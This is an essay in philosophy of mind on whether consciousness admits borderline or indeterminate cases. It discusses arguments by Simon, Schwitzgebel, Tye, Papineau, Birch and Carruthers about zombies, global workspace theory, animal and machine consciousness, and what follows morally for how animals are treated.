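Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, thinks that Antony's conditions for conceiving of borderline cases are too weak as stated and probably too strong as intended. He argues for much the same conclusion in a different way, with a premise about vague words and another about zombies. (The zombies here are physically identical to people, not just alike in behaviour.) The argument runs as follows:

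1. Every borderline case fits some description that shows a competent speaker *why* it is borderline. If Al is five foot ten, this shows why he is borderline tall for an ordinary European man. An income of about $200,000 can do the same for "rich". It isn't enough to describe Al as "borderline tall", because this says that he is a borderline case without showing why.
2. Zombies are conceivable. However much a speaker knows about a creature's physical make-up and about how to use the words, she can't deduce from this that the creature isn't definitely a zombie.
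3. If a physical description did show her why a creature was borderline conscious, she could make exactly this deduction. A borderline conscious creature isn't *definitely* unconscious, so it isn't definitely a zombie.
4. No physical description can therefore show why a creature is borderline conscious.
5. Descriptions that mention experience don't do it either.
6. So there are no borderline cases of "phenomenally conscious".

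Steps 3 and 4 are easier to see in symbols. Let $R(x)$ be a physical description of creature $x$, and let $N$ be the rules for using the relevant words. As before, $\triangle$ means "it is definite that" and $\triangledown$ means "it is indefinite whether". If $R(x)$ showed why $x$ was a borderline case, a speaker could reason

$$R(x)\wedge N\;\Rightarrow\;\triangledown C(x)\;\Rightarrow\;\neg\triangle\neg C(x)$$

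where $C(x)$ means that $x$ is conscious. But if zombies are conceivable, she can't get from the left-hand side to the right-hand side, however detailed $R(x)$ is. (Simon also supposes, for the sake of the argument, that the attitudes appropriate to borderline cases aren't appropriate to anything else.)

He defends step 5 by going through candidate borderline cases. We might describe a creature that is definitely either in pain or feeling nothing, where it is vague which. But we would still have to explain how that could be vague. We might describe someone falling asleep, or listening to fainter and fainter sounds until she can't tell whether she hears anything. But her experience could stop at an exact moment, even if she doesn't notice it.

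Simon's argument requires only that zombies be conceivable. This makes it harder for physicalists to avoid, because many of them grant that zombies are conceivable and deny only that they are possible. Simon allows two ways out. First, if physics describes only how matter is structured and behaves, and matter's inner nature helps to explain consciousness, then concepts we don't yet have might reveal borderline cases. Second, there might be no fact about whether a creature is conscious for some reason other than vagueness, such as unsettled reference.

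A physicalist should probably resist step 1. The step is plausible for words like "tall" and "rich", because anyone can look at the borderline cases and see what makes them borderline. But borderline states of consciousness, if there are any, may be impossible for anyone to examine in this way. Simon regards the conclusion about consciousness as a surprising prediction of his principle about vague words, but someone who already has good reasons to expect borderline cases could treat consciousness as a counterexample to the principle.

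Simon accepts that it can be vague whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle, because the person definitely feels something either way. His conclusion is about whole creatures at a given time, so it doesn't directly conflict with the local claim. But the same reasoning seems to apply to single brain events. No physical description of how the viewer's brain represented the disc in the metacontrast experiment would show a competent speaker that the representation was borderline conscious. It would therefore be hard to accept Simon's argument about creatures and still say that it is vague whether the viewer experienced the disc.

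### Why we might fail to imagine them

Schwitzgebel thinks the objection sets an impossible condition, that we imagine what a borderline conscious state is like before we believe in one. If a state is borderline conscious, there isn't determinately anything it is like to be in it. To imagine what it is like, we have to imagine a determinate experience, which is not a borderline case. Rejecting borderline consciousness on these grounds is like refusing to believe in borderline shades of green until someone finds one that matches a sample of definite green.

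Schwitzgebel compares this with a child who first hears of the square root of $-1$ and complains that nobody can count $3i$ sheep. The child is right, but counting sheep is the wrong test of whether such numbers make sense. He thinks borderline consciousness, like imaginary numbers, involves no contradiction. If we knew that a workspace above a certain size was enough for consciousness and that one below a certain smaller size wasn't, we could study the workspaces in between. Their status might gradually stop seeming mysterious, though we still couldn't imagine them from the inside.

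A critic might also object that consciousness is unlike baldness because some bald men are closer than others to being borderline cases, while no clearly conscious state seems closer than another to being unconscious. Schwitzgebel answers that some ordinary vague words are like this too. Cars, lorries and bicycles all seem equally clear examples of vehicles, but it is unclear whether a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a vehicle.

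Papineau, who reviewed Tye's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, draws on Nagel's distinction between two ways of imagining a mental state. When we imagine it sympathetically, we put ourselves into a conscious state that resembles it. If we succeeded in imagining a borderline state this way, our imagining would itself be only borderline conscious. We can also think about a state from the outside, and there is no obvious difficulty in thinking about a borderline state this way. We can easily conceive of a brain representation that is only just available to guide action. If consciousness consists in being available in this way, we have conceived of a borderline case of consciousness, whether or not it seems to us that we have.

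As Papineau explains, Geoffrey Hall's article *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2022) uses the logic of vagueness to examine how vagueness in consciousness could spread to our knowledge of it and prevent us from definitely knowing that a given case is borderline. This could happen if you can know from the inside what state you are in only when you are consciously aware of it. If it is indeterminate whether you are conscious, it would then also be indeterminate whether you are aware of your state, and so whether you have this knowledge. You could never give a clear example from your own experience, even if you were often in such states. The lack of clear examples, which Antony and Simon count against vagueness, would then be what we should expect if consciousness were vague.

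These replies explain why we might fail to imagine borderline cases that exist, but they don't show that any do. Schwitzgebel needs the argument from gradual differences between systems to show that. If that argument is sound, it outweighs the intuition that there are no borderline cases, because we would have that intuition whether or not there were any.

### Tye's divided answer

Tye defended borderline consciousness in 1996 and 2000. One of his examples was a tone that fades until the listener can't tell whether she still hears it. By 2021 he had rejected this example, because a person can hear silence. The listener is conscious throughout, and only what she hears becomes unclear.

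*Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), a blog post by Schwitzgebel, describes the paradox that opens Tye's book. The first argument is that consciousness must be vague if it is physical or depends on something physical, since nearly all physical properties have fuzzy boundaries. The second is that it can't be vague, because we can't conceive of a borderline case. Schwitzgebel thinks the second argument is weaker. Tye himself calls our failure to conceive of such cases only "prima facie evidence" that the concept is sharp, and Schwitzgebel thinks a materialist should look for another explanation of that failure.

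Tye responds by dividing consciousness into two elements. He writes the name of the first as the word "consciousness" followed by a star, so we can call it star-consciousness. It is a bare quality without any content, and even quarks have it. The other element is representation of a particular kind. A state must represent something, such as a colour or a sound, and be ready to guide action and thought. If $S$ stands for star-consciousness and $R$ for this kind of representation, then for any state $e$,

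$$C(e)\leftrightarrow S(e)\wedge R(e)$$

Tye says that $S$ is always either present or absent but that $R$ can be vague. On his view, the particles in a rock have star-consciousness, but the rock isn't conscious because none of its states represents anything in the right way. In an animal, star-consciousness is somehow *transferred* from the particles to the states that do represent things in the right way. Tye compares this with a play whose acts are all elegant. The play as a whole is elegant only if the acts fit together properly.

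Tye's view requires a new fundamental property that every particle has and no physicist has detected, and it may still allow borderline cases of consciousness. The philosopher P.D. Magnus, commenting on the blog post, imagines particles from deep space that lack star-consciousness and replace the ordinary particles in his body a few at a time. One or two replacements surely wouldn't make him unconscious, but replacing all of them should. Schwitzgebel replies that Tye could say that a single ordinary particle is enough for consciousness, or that the two kinds of particles repel each other, but he finds both answers ad hoc.

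Tye admits that it can be vague whether a brain state is ready to guide action in the right way. Papineau's main criticism is that this makes it unclear why star-consciousness should transfer to one borderline state and not to another that is almost the same. Tye rejects ordinary physicalism because any exact cut-off would be arbitrary, but his own view seems to need one. Papineau thinks it would be simpler to drop the assumption that consciousness is sharp and accept that representations which are only just ready to guide action are borderline conscious.

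Tye's comment on the blog post suggests that he would like to hold the position without a clear defender, on which there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious but not always about its particular experiences. He says there that in the borderline cases it is vague *what* someone is conscious of. But in the book he writes that we are "wrong" to say that borderline states of consciousness are impossible, and Schwitzgebel takes him to allow that there may be no fact about whether some animals are conscious.

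Suppose that a snail has just one state that might be conscious, and that it is vague whether this state represents anything in the right way. There are three things that Tye could say:

- *The transfer is vague too.* There is then no fact about whether the snail's state has star-consciousness, and even star-consciousness has borderline cases.
- *The transfer has an exact cut-off.* There is always a fact about whether the state has star-consciousness. For this to give a definite answer about the snail, any state that receives star-consciousness must also count as representing in the right way. This is the combination we are looking for, but Papineau's objection applies to it.
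- *Only particles have star-consciousness sharply.* We then know that every particle in the snail has it, but so does every particle in a rock, and this doesn't tell us whether the snail is conscious.

Even with an exact cut-off, Tye would accept less of the local claim than Dennett and Kinsbourne do. Shane Wagoner, another reader of the blog post, distinguishes two ways in which it can be vague what someone experiences. The person might feel a definite pressure that is a borderline case of pain, which is Tye's own example. Or there might be no fact about which of two definite things the person experiences. Colour phi is supposed to be a case of the second kind, and Wagoner points out that Tye gives no examples of that kind. Saying that it is vague *what* someone experiences also doesn't help with the disc, where the doubt is about whether the person experienced it at all.

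### Machines with partial workspaces

In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel argues that indeterminacy could be rare in people and common in machines. He assumes for the sake of argument that machines can be conscious and that global workspace theory is true. In Dehaene's version of the theory, information nearly always either ignites fully or fails to enter the workspace. Schwitzgebel compares this with basketball, where it is nearly always clear whether the ball has gone through the hoop.

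A machine needn't work like this. An engineer could build a robot that sends information about movement to one set of subsystems and information about speech to another, with only a few connections between them. The robot might have several workspaces that partly overlap, and a piece of information might reach only half of its subsystems. The subsystems might also share so little information that it is unclear whether the robot has a workspace at all.

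Partial broadcasts don't automatically make it indeterminate whether the *robot* is conscious. Suppose a system has ten subsystems and information is conscious if it reaches enough of them, where the permissible thresholds for "enough" are four, six and eight.

| System | Subsystems that each piece of information reaches | Some information is conscious if the threshold is 4 | If it is 6 | If it is 8 | Is the system conscious? |
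|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 1 or 9 | true | true | true | determinately yes |
| Robot with only partial broadcasts | always 5 | true | false | false | indeterminate |
| Robot with an occasional full broadcast | usually 5, sometimes 9 | true | true | true | determinately yes |

The robot with only partial broadcasts is like the system in case three, which had only 80-millisecond events, except that the doubt is about how far information spreads rather than how long it lasts. The robot with an occasional full broadcast is like the person in case one.

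If a machine has overlapping workspaces, there might be no answer to how many subjects it contains, even if it definitely contains some experience. When a person sits on a wet park bench, seeing the trees, feeling the damp and remembering how small the trees used to be are normally all parts of one experience. In the machine, the sight of the trees might be joined to the feeling of damp, and the feeling of damp to the memory, without the sight being joined to the memory. The global claim is about whether there is a subject at all, so someone could reject it and still accept that the number of subjects can be indeterminate.

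Schwitzgebel thinks most other theories would lead to similar conclusions. Dennett compares consciousness to fame, which can be partial, and higher-order theories probably allow for partly developed awareness. Integrated information theory is an exception, because its axioms require every experience to be unified and to have exact boundaries. On that theory, there would still be a definite answer to whether a machine with an unusual design is conscious, though Schwitzgebel thinks the axioms have other consequences that are hard to accept.

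He also wonders whether people are less different from such machines than they seem. Perhaps much of what we don't attend to is neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious, and introspection and memory make our experience look more definite than it was. An engineer could reduce the indeterminacy in a machine by giving it a single workspace and making every broadcast either complete or absent. We would then know how far the machine's information spreads, but we would still need to know whether spreading information this way is enough to make it conscious.

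## Does the word "conscious" apply definitely beyond adult humans?

Suppose a robot has a single workspace in which every broadcast is either complete or absent. There may be no answer to whether it is conscious, even though it isn't halfway along any scale. Papineau's argument in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002) would explain why. Each of us learns what consciousness is from our own case, and he thinks our own case doesn't settle what the word "conscious" refers to.

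### Thinking of an experience as "this"

When you look at a ripe tomato and attend to how the red looks, you can think of your experience as *this* feeling without knowing anything about your brain. A neuroscientist could think of the same state as activity in certain neurons. Philosophers call your concept of the experience a phenomenal concept. Carruthers compares using it to pointing inwardly at the experience and thinking "this".

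You can imagine a zombie version of yourself, physically identical to you but without experience, which seems to show that experience is something more than the brain. Many materialists reply that you can imagine this only because your phenomenal and physical concepts of your experience have no logical connection, even though both refer to the same brain state. People could once wonder in the same way whether the morning star was the evening star.

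In *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2022) argues that this reply faces a problem. What we believe about a thing usually helps to determine which thing we are thinking about. For example, your belief that platypuses are egg-laying mammals helps to explain why your concept refers to platypuses. But on the materialist's view, much of what people believe about consciousness is false, including that it can't be physical and that introspection reveals its whole nature. Someone who only half understands the word "arthritis" can rely on doctors, but we can't rely on experts in the same way for "consciousness", because they can only explain the word by referring us back to our own experiences.

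That leaves the way each of us applies the concept. You apply it to your experience of a blue sky but not to digesting your breakfast. If all the states you would apply it to share a physical property that your other states lack, the materialist can say that the concept refers to that property. But more than one property may fit.

### Two properties that come apart

According to Birch, Papineau's argument concerns two properties that conscious states have in humans. One is a functional property, $F$, such as entering a global workspace. The other, $N$, is the neuronal mechanism that performs this function in our brains, perhaps involving particular cells in the cortex. Birch assumes, optimistically, that science will eventually identify both.

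In adult humans, a brain event $e$ has one property exactly when it has the other:

$$F(e)\leftrightarrow N(e)$$

So every state you correctly think of as conscious has both properties, and nothing in your concept or your use of it makes either one the property you refer to.

Other animals may have only one of the two. The neocortex evolved after the ancestors of mammals separated from other lineages, so any global workspace in a bird or an octopus must be made of different parts. Dehaene has written that he wouldn't be surprised to find a similar workspace in all mammals and probably in many birds and fish. Suppose he is right about crows, and an engineer builds a workspace into a robot.

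| | Has $F$ | Has $N$ | Conscious, if the word refers to $F$ | Conscious, if it refers to $N$ | Is it conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | yes | yes | true | true | determinately yes |
| Crow | yes | no | true | false | indeterminate |
| Robot with a workspace | yes | no | true | false | indeterminate |
| Thermostat | no | no | false | false | determinately no |

The crow clearly has $F$ and clearly lacks $N$, so it is like the petroleum product in Papineau's whale-oil example. A better microscope or a more exact clock wouldn't settle whether the word "conscious" applies to it. Block and Papineau both think that we can't find out which of the two properties is consciousness, but Block assumes that one of them is, while Papineau thinks there is no fact to find out.

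Birch calls this indeterminacy radical and contrasts it with a mild kind that comes from gradual evolution. Some animals probably once had a cortex that was only partly layered, and they would have been borderline cases if consciousness required a layered cortex. But every living mammal definitely has a neocortex, so few living animals, if any, would be borderline in this way. By contrast, the choice between $F$ and $N$ could affect birds, reptiles, fish, octopuses, insects and future machines all at once.

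The philosopher Nicholas Shea suggested that the concept of consciousness may refer to whichever candidate explains why the predictions we make with it succeed. For example, you are likely to remember seeing something if you saw it consciously, and you almost certainly won't if you saw it unconsciously. Birch replies that both candidates explain this. A psychologist can explain your memory by how the workspace feeds information to memory systems, and a neuroscientist can explain it by how the cells that make up the workspace connect to the cells that store memories.

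The point in dispute is whether predictions about what a creature with different cells *consciously* sees can succeed. Someone who argues that $F$ explains more because the same predictions would succeed in such a creature is assuming that they can.

The argument targets only materialists who think that phenomenal concepts reveal little or nothing about what they refer to. A dualist, who believes in a special non-physical property that matches our ordinary beliefs about consciousness, can say that "conscious" refers to that property. Her problem is then to find out which animals have it.

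### All or none in us, a matter of degree elsewhere

Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He thinks global workspace theory is the best theory of human consciousness, and that in humans a content is either broadcast throughout the workspace or not, as experiments on ignition suggest. He identifies consciousness with this broadcasting of perceptual content, and denies that experiences have further properties, or "qualia", that make them feel as they do.

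Other species have workspaces that resemble ours only to some degree. In *The problem of animal consciousness*, Carruthers (2017) lists systems that receive broadcasts in humans, including those for speech, awareness of one's own mental states, long-term memory and sustained emotional reactions. An animal might have some of these, lack others, and have simpler versions of the rest.

He argues in *The Negative Semantic Argument* that nothing in how we use phenomenal concepts determines how much resemblance is enough, so we could only stipulate an amount.

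Even comparing two animals requires choices that we haven't made. Suppose that an animal's planning is 80% similar to ours, but its awareness of its own mental states is only 20% similar. If $p$ and $r$ are these two similarities and $w$ is the weight we give to planning, its overall similarity is

$$s=wp+(1-w)r$$

With $w=0.75$ the animal scores 0.65, and with $w=0.25$ it scores 0.35. If the threshold for consciousness is 0.5, the animal counts as conscious under the first weighting but not the second. The numbers are invented, but nobody knows of a fact that would make one weighting correct.

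To avoid setting a fixed score, Carruthers considers asking whether an animal's perception is more like our conscious perception or our unconscious perception. Similarly, we might count a shade as red if it is closer to a typical red than to a typical yellow. But we would draw the line elsewhere if we compared red with blue instead of yellow, and much of what happens in an animal's mind may not resemble either kind of human perception.

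As Black explains in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy* (2020), Carruthers accepts that scientists could justifiably call an animal conscious if it resembled us closely enough on every reasonable weighting. He thinks very few animals do, and perhaps none.

Carruthers rejects what might seem a more natural view, that the animals in between are partly conscious, because he thinks the idea of a partly conscious state makes no sense. His negative argument therefore depends on an assumption that Schwitzgebel would deny.

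### The goldfish that could judge

Carruthers's positive argument, which doesn't need that assumption, concerns what would have to be true for an animal to have states like *this*. In *The Positive Semantic Argument*, he compares the question to one about neighbourhoods. While looking for somewhere to live, you visit a street and say, "This is the sort of neighbourhood for us." You may not be able to explain what you like about it. Another neighbourhood is of the same sort if you would judge it to be so when you saw it, given the same tastes.

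By analogy, a creature has experiences like mine if it would judge some of its own states to be like *this* were it to have the dispositions that lead me to make such judgments.

This test works for other adults, who already have such dispositions. But giving a monkey the ability to think about its own perceptions would alter the kind of mind it has, whereas visiting a second neighbourhood doesn't change the neighbourhood. We would then be testing an imaginary creature with a more human mind, and Carruthers concludes that there is no fact about whether the real monkey is conscious.

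Simon, in his review of Carruthers's *Human and Animal Minds*, uses the example of a goldfish. Applying the test to it requires imagining the goldfish with a workspace and a human-like ability to reflect on it. The imaginary goldfish would correctly judge that it was conscious, so the real one would pass whatever its mind was like, which makes the test far too easy. The test may also give no answer about a particular state of the real goldfish, because two equally small changes to its mind might each let it make the judgment, but the state might enter the workspace after only one of them.

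Carruthers thinks we have no better test than this of whether goldfish are conscious, because if there are no qualia, "states like this" can only mean states that I would classify with mine. Anyone who thinks that research could reveal what my conscious states have in common will disagree, and could conclude that this is a bad test and that a better one might give an answer.

### Definite experiences, indefinite creatures

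In the comments on *The Positive Semantic Argument*, Carruthers allows that contents can be conscious even if nobody remembers or reports them. A content might enter the workspace and have some effects before other activity suppresses it. On this view, the viewer in the metacontrast experiment was conscious of the disc if and only if it entered her workspace, even though she later denied being conscious of it. There is a fact about whether it entered, although scientists would need a well-supported theory to find out.

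Carruthers holds that adult humans are definitely conscious and that each of their mental states is definitely conscious or definitely not. He also holds that for most or all other animals there is no fact about whether they are conscious. He is a clearer example than Block of rejecting the local claim about people while accepting the global claim about other creatures. His position shows that an argument for indeterminacy about animals doesn't have to start from indeterminacy in human experience.

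This is consistent with the earlier proof that a doubtful creature must have at least one doubtful event, because the doubtful events are in the animal. It also allows some indeterminacy of timing in people, since even ignition takes time to build up.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Black objects that Carruthers's reasoning would also mean there is no fact about whether other people are conscious. Humans differ from one another in memory, perception and thought, so other people's workspaces resemble mine only to some degree. If nothing fixes how much resemblance is enough, I can't say that you are conscious.

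This objection isn't convincing for ordinary adults. The differences between us don't matter if we all count as conscious on every reasonable weighting. We can also think about our own experiences, so we pass the test in the positive argument.

Carruthers's view is much more troubling when applied to some humans. He accepts that there is no fact about whether infants, young children and some adults with brain damage are conscious. Black thinks an adequate theory should help scientists say when a person gains or loses consciousness, as Dehaene hopes to do for patients who can't communicate. Carruthers would say that once we know what an infant perceives, wants and remembers, there is nothing left to find out. Many readers will see the claim that there is no fact about whether a crying baby feels anything as a good reason to doubt one of his premises.

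Simon finds a related tension in the book. Carruthers says that human mental states are always definitely conscious or definitely not, but later makes an exception for infants. Simon suggests that Carruthers limit this claim to the mental states of beings that are definitely conscious. The claim would then not cover infants or animals, which would remove the contradiction, though Simon doubts that introspection can support so strong a claim even about adults.

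Birch (2020), in *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness*, accuses Carruthers of a double standard. People find it obvious that consciousness doesn't come in degrees and that there is a fact about whether a given animal is conscious. Carruthers treats the first belief as beyond revision but gives up the second. If science can overturn one of them, it might overturn the first instead, and we could then say that some animals are borderline conscious. Whether those animals are conscious would still be indeterminate, but the indeterminacy would cover fewer animals if most were clearly conscious or clearly not.

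### Could research discover what the word refers to?

Perhaps consciousness, like gold, is a natural kind, a group of things with a shared nature that research can reveal. The word "conscious" could then definitely apply or not apply to animals we have never considered.

Carruthers discusses two things "conscious" might refer to: having a centre for the mind, which lets many systems coordinate their activities around the same information, and having a network that provides such a centre, similar to the one for attention in humans. According to Simon, a good number of animals would definitely be conscious on either option. Carruthers rejects both because neither explains why consciousness puzzles us so much, and because we don't intend words for our experiences to pick out natural kinds.

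Simon replies that a word can refer to a natural kind whether or not its speakers intend it to. On a view called reference magnetism, when our use of a word fits several things about equally well, the word refers to the most natural of them. We might not know which one that is, but this would be ordinary ignorance. Birch adds that many animals may definitely share a core broadcasting mechanism with us, and thinks Carruthers dismisses this possibility too early. Black points out that this possibility is also closer to how workspace theorists such as Baars and Dehaene understand their own theory.

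I think this is the best reply to Carruthers's argument from degrees of resemblance. A basic workspace is a more natural kind than a workspace with exactly the human set of attached systems, just as *wing* is a more natural kind than *wing with this arrangement of feathers*. But the reply is less effective against Papineau. A psychologist may find $F$ the more natural category, while a biologist who studies mammals may prefer $N$. Reference magnetism helps only if one of them is more natural overall, and it is hard to see what would make it so.

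Black himself proposes that phenomenal concepts include some information about function. By attending to our experience, we can tell that it gives us a continually updated map of our body and surroundings, which we use to make decisions. Black thinks this would let scientists pick out a core set of functions and would largely remove Papineau's problem. However, he claims only that these functions are necessary for consciousness. An animal without them would definitely not be conscious, but the crow has them, and we still wouldn't know whether they were enough.

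### Barcellos on meaning and representation

Barcellos (2025), in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, gives two further arguments against Carruthers. The first is about what people have in mind when they think of an experience as "this". A dualist may mean something non-physical, and a panpsychist may mean a quality found in all matter. Few people mean content that their brain has broadcast to many systems. If our intentions determine what we refer to, it is doubtful that we refer to what Carruthers says we do. If our intentions don't determine this, Carruthers can't rule out natural kinds on the grounds that we don't intend to refer to them.

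Carruthers could say that our dispositions to classify experiences matter, rather than our intentions. Barcellos answers that Carruthers's writings are unclear about this, and that people from different backgrounds may have different dispositions. That is a fair criticism of Carruthers's theory of meaning. But if people mean different things by "conscious", the word seems *less* likely to apply definitely to fish.

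The second argument is that representation comes in degrees. The word "meat" once meant food in general and later came to mean flesh, and there were presumably times in between when it didn't clearly mean either. Wings also evolved gradually, and states that represent things probably did too. Barcellos concludes that if consciousness is just broadcast representation, it must also come in degrees, which contradicts Carruthers's claim that it is all or nothing.

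Carruthers has a good answer to part of this. When you look at a drawing that could be a rat or a man, it may be unclear for a moment which one your brain represents, but you are definitely seeing something. The point about evolution is harder to answer, because it suggests that some creatures' states were borderline cases of representing anything at all. But those creatures would be very simple animals, and Carruthers already says there is no fact about whether they are conscious. Barcellos may have shown that the theory is inconsistent, but has not shown that there is a fact about whether animals are conscious.

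### Does anything of moral importance depend on it?

Birch describes an experiment in which a researcher injected acid into pygmy octopuses. The octopuses groomed the injured spot, stopped when they had a local anaesthetic, and came to prefer the chamber where they had received it. They clearly treated the injury as bad, but most people would still want to know whether it hurt.

Birch thinks this matters because a creature's interests deserve more weight if it consciously experiences their satisfaction or frustration than if it behaves similarly but feels nothing. If an octopus has $F$ but not $N$, there is no fact about whether it is conscious, so there is no fact about whether its interests deserve the extra weight. We still have to decide how to treat it. Birch considers four rules for treating such animals and finds a problem with each.

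| Rule for an animal that is neither definitely conscious nor definitely not | Problem |
|---|---|
| Treat it either way, but be consistent | An arbitrary choice about birds then commits you on octopuses and robots |
| Treat it as conscious whenever it might suffer | If you can save only one victim from torture, it makes no difference that one of them *definitely* feels it |
| Do the same, but always put definitely conscious animals first | You favour animals with brain mechanisms like yours just because they are like yours |
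| Do the same, but give definitely conscious animals some extra weight | You still favour your own kind of brain, and nobody can say how much extra weight is right |

The last two rules can give very different results. Suppose you can spare either one pig or three octopuses the same injury. If the pig counts double because it is definitely conscious, you would spare the octopuses, by three to two, but if definitely conscious animals always come first, you would spare the pig however many octopuses there were.

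Birch argues against favouring our own kind of brain by imagining a species of bird that evolves human-level thought. The birds develop a concept of consciousness from their own experiences, and it applies definitely to creatures with the bird version of the neuronal mechanism but not definitely to us. By the same reasoning, they could give our interests less weight than their own. If we would object to that, we should hesitate to do the same to birds.

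Birch doesn't conclude that materialism is false, since an unwelcome consequence isn't evidence against a theory. But the example suggests a solution he doesn't adopt. The birds and the humans disagree about whose neurons matter, but they share $F$. Both could ask which properties deserve moral concern instead of what "conscious" refers to. It would be surprising if the type of cell mattered more than what the cells do.

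In an essay on the OUPblog, Carruthers suggests that sympathy may be all we need for ethics. He distinguishes sympathy, which requires only understanding what a creature wants and what is frustrating it, from empathy, which requires imagining what an experience is like. We can know that an octopus is trying to escape from something it treats as harmful, and care about that, without settling whether the octopus is conscious. The same would apply to a baby.

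Carruthers's claim that the indeterminacy doesn't matter is therefore partly a claim about ethics, and his book defends it only modestly. Simon reports that Carruthers offers some reasonable moral theories on which consciousness isn't what matters, such as one that counts the satisfaction of desires whether or not anyone feels it. But Carruthers doesn't argue against the view that only *felt* pleasure and pain matter, and he accepts that on this view there will sometimes be no fact about whether an animal's pain is bad. Whether the indeterminacy matters morally depends on which of these theories is right.

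The local claim raises a much smaller moral problem. Suppose a nurse gives you an injection, and there is no fact about whether you felt a brief sting. You are still definitely someone who can suffer, and the nurse still has to treat you as one. If you are in pain for ten minutes and there is no fact about whether you felt the first 200 milliseconds, the indeterminate part is about 0.03% of that time.

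The doubt could extend to a whole operation if an anaesthetic worked as Brazier suggested, by making the patient forget each moment as it passed. Her doctors would then have to consider seriously whether to use that drug. But they wouldn't have to ask whether her interests deserve the weight we give a conscious being's, a question Birch thinks has no answer for the octopus.
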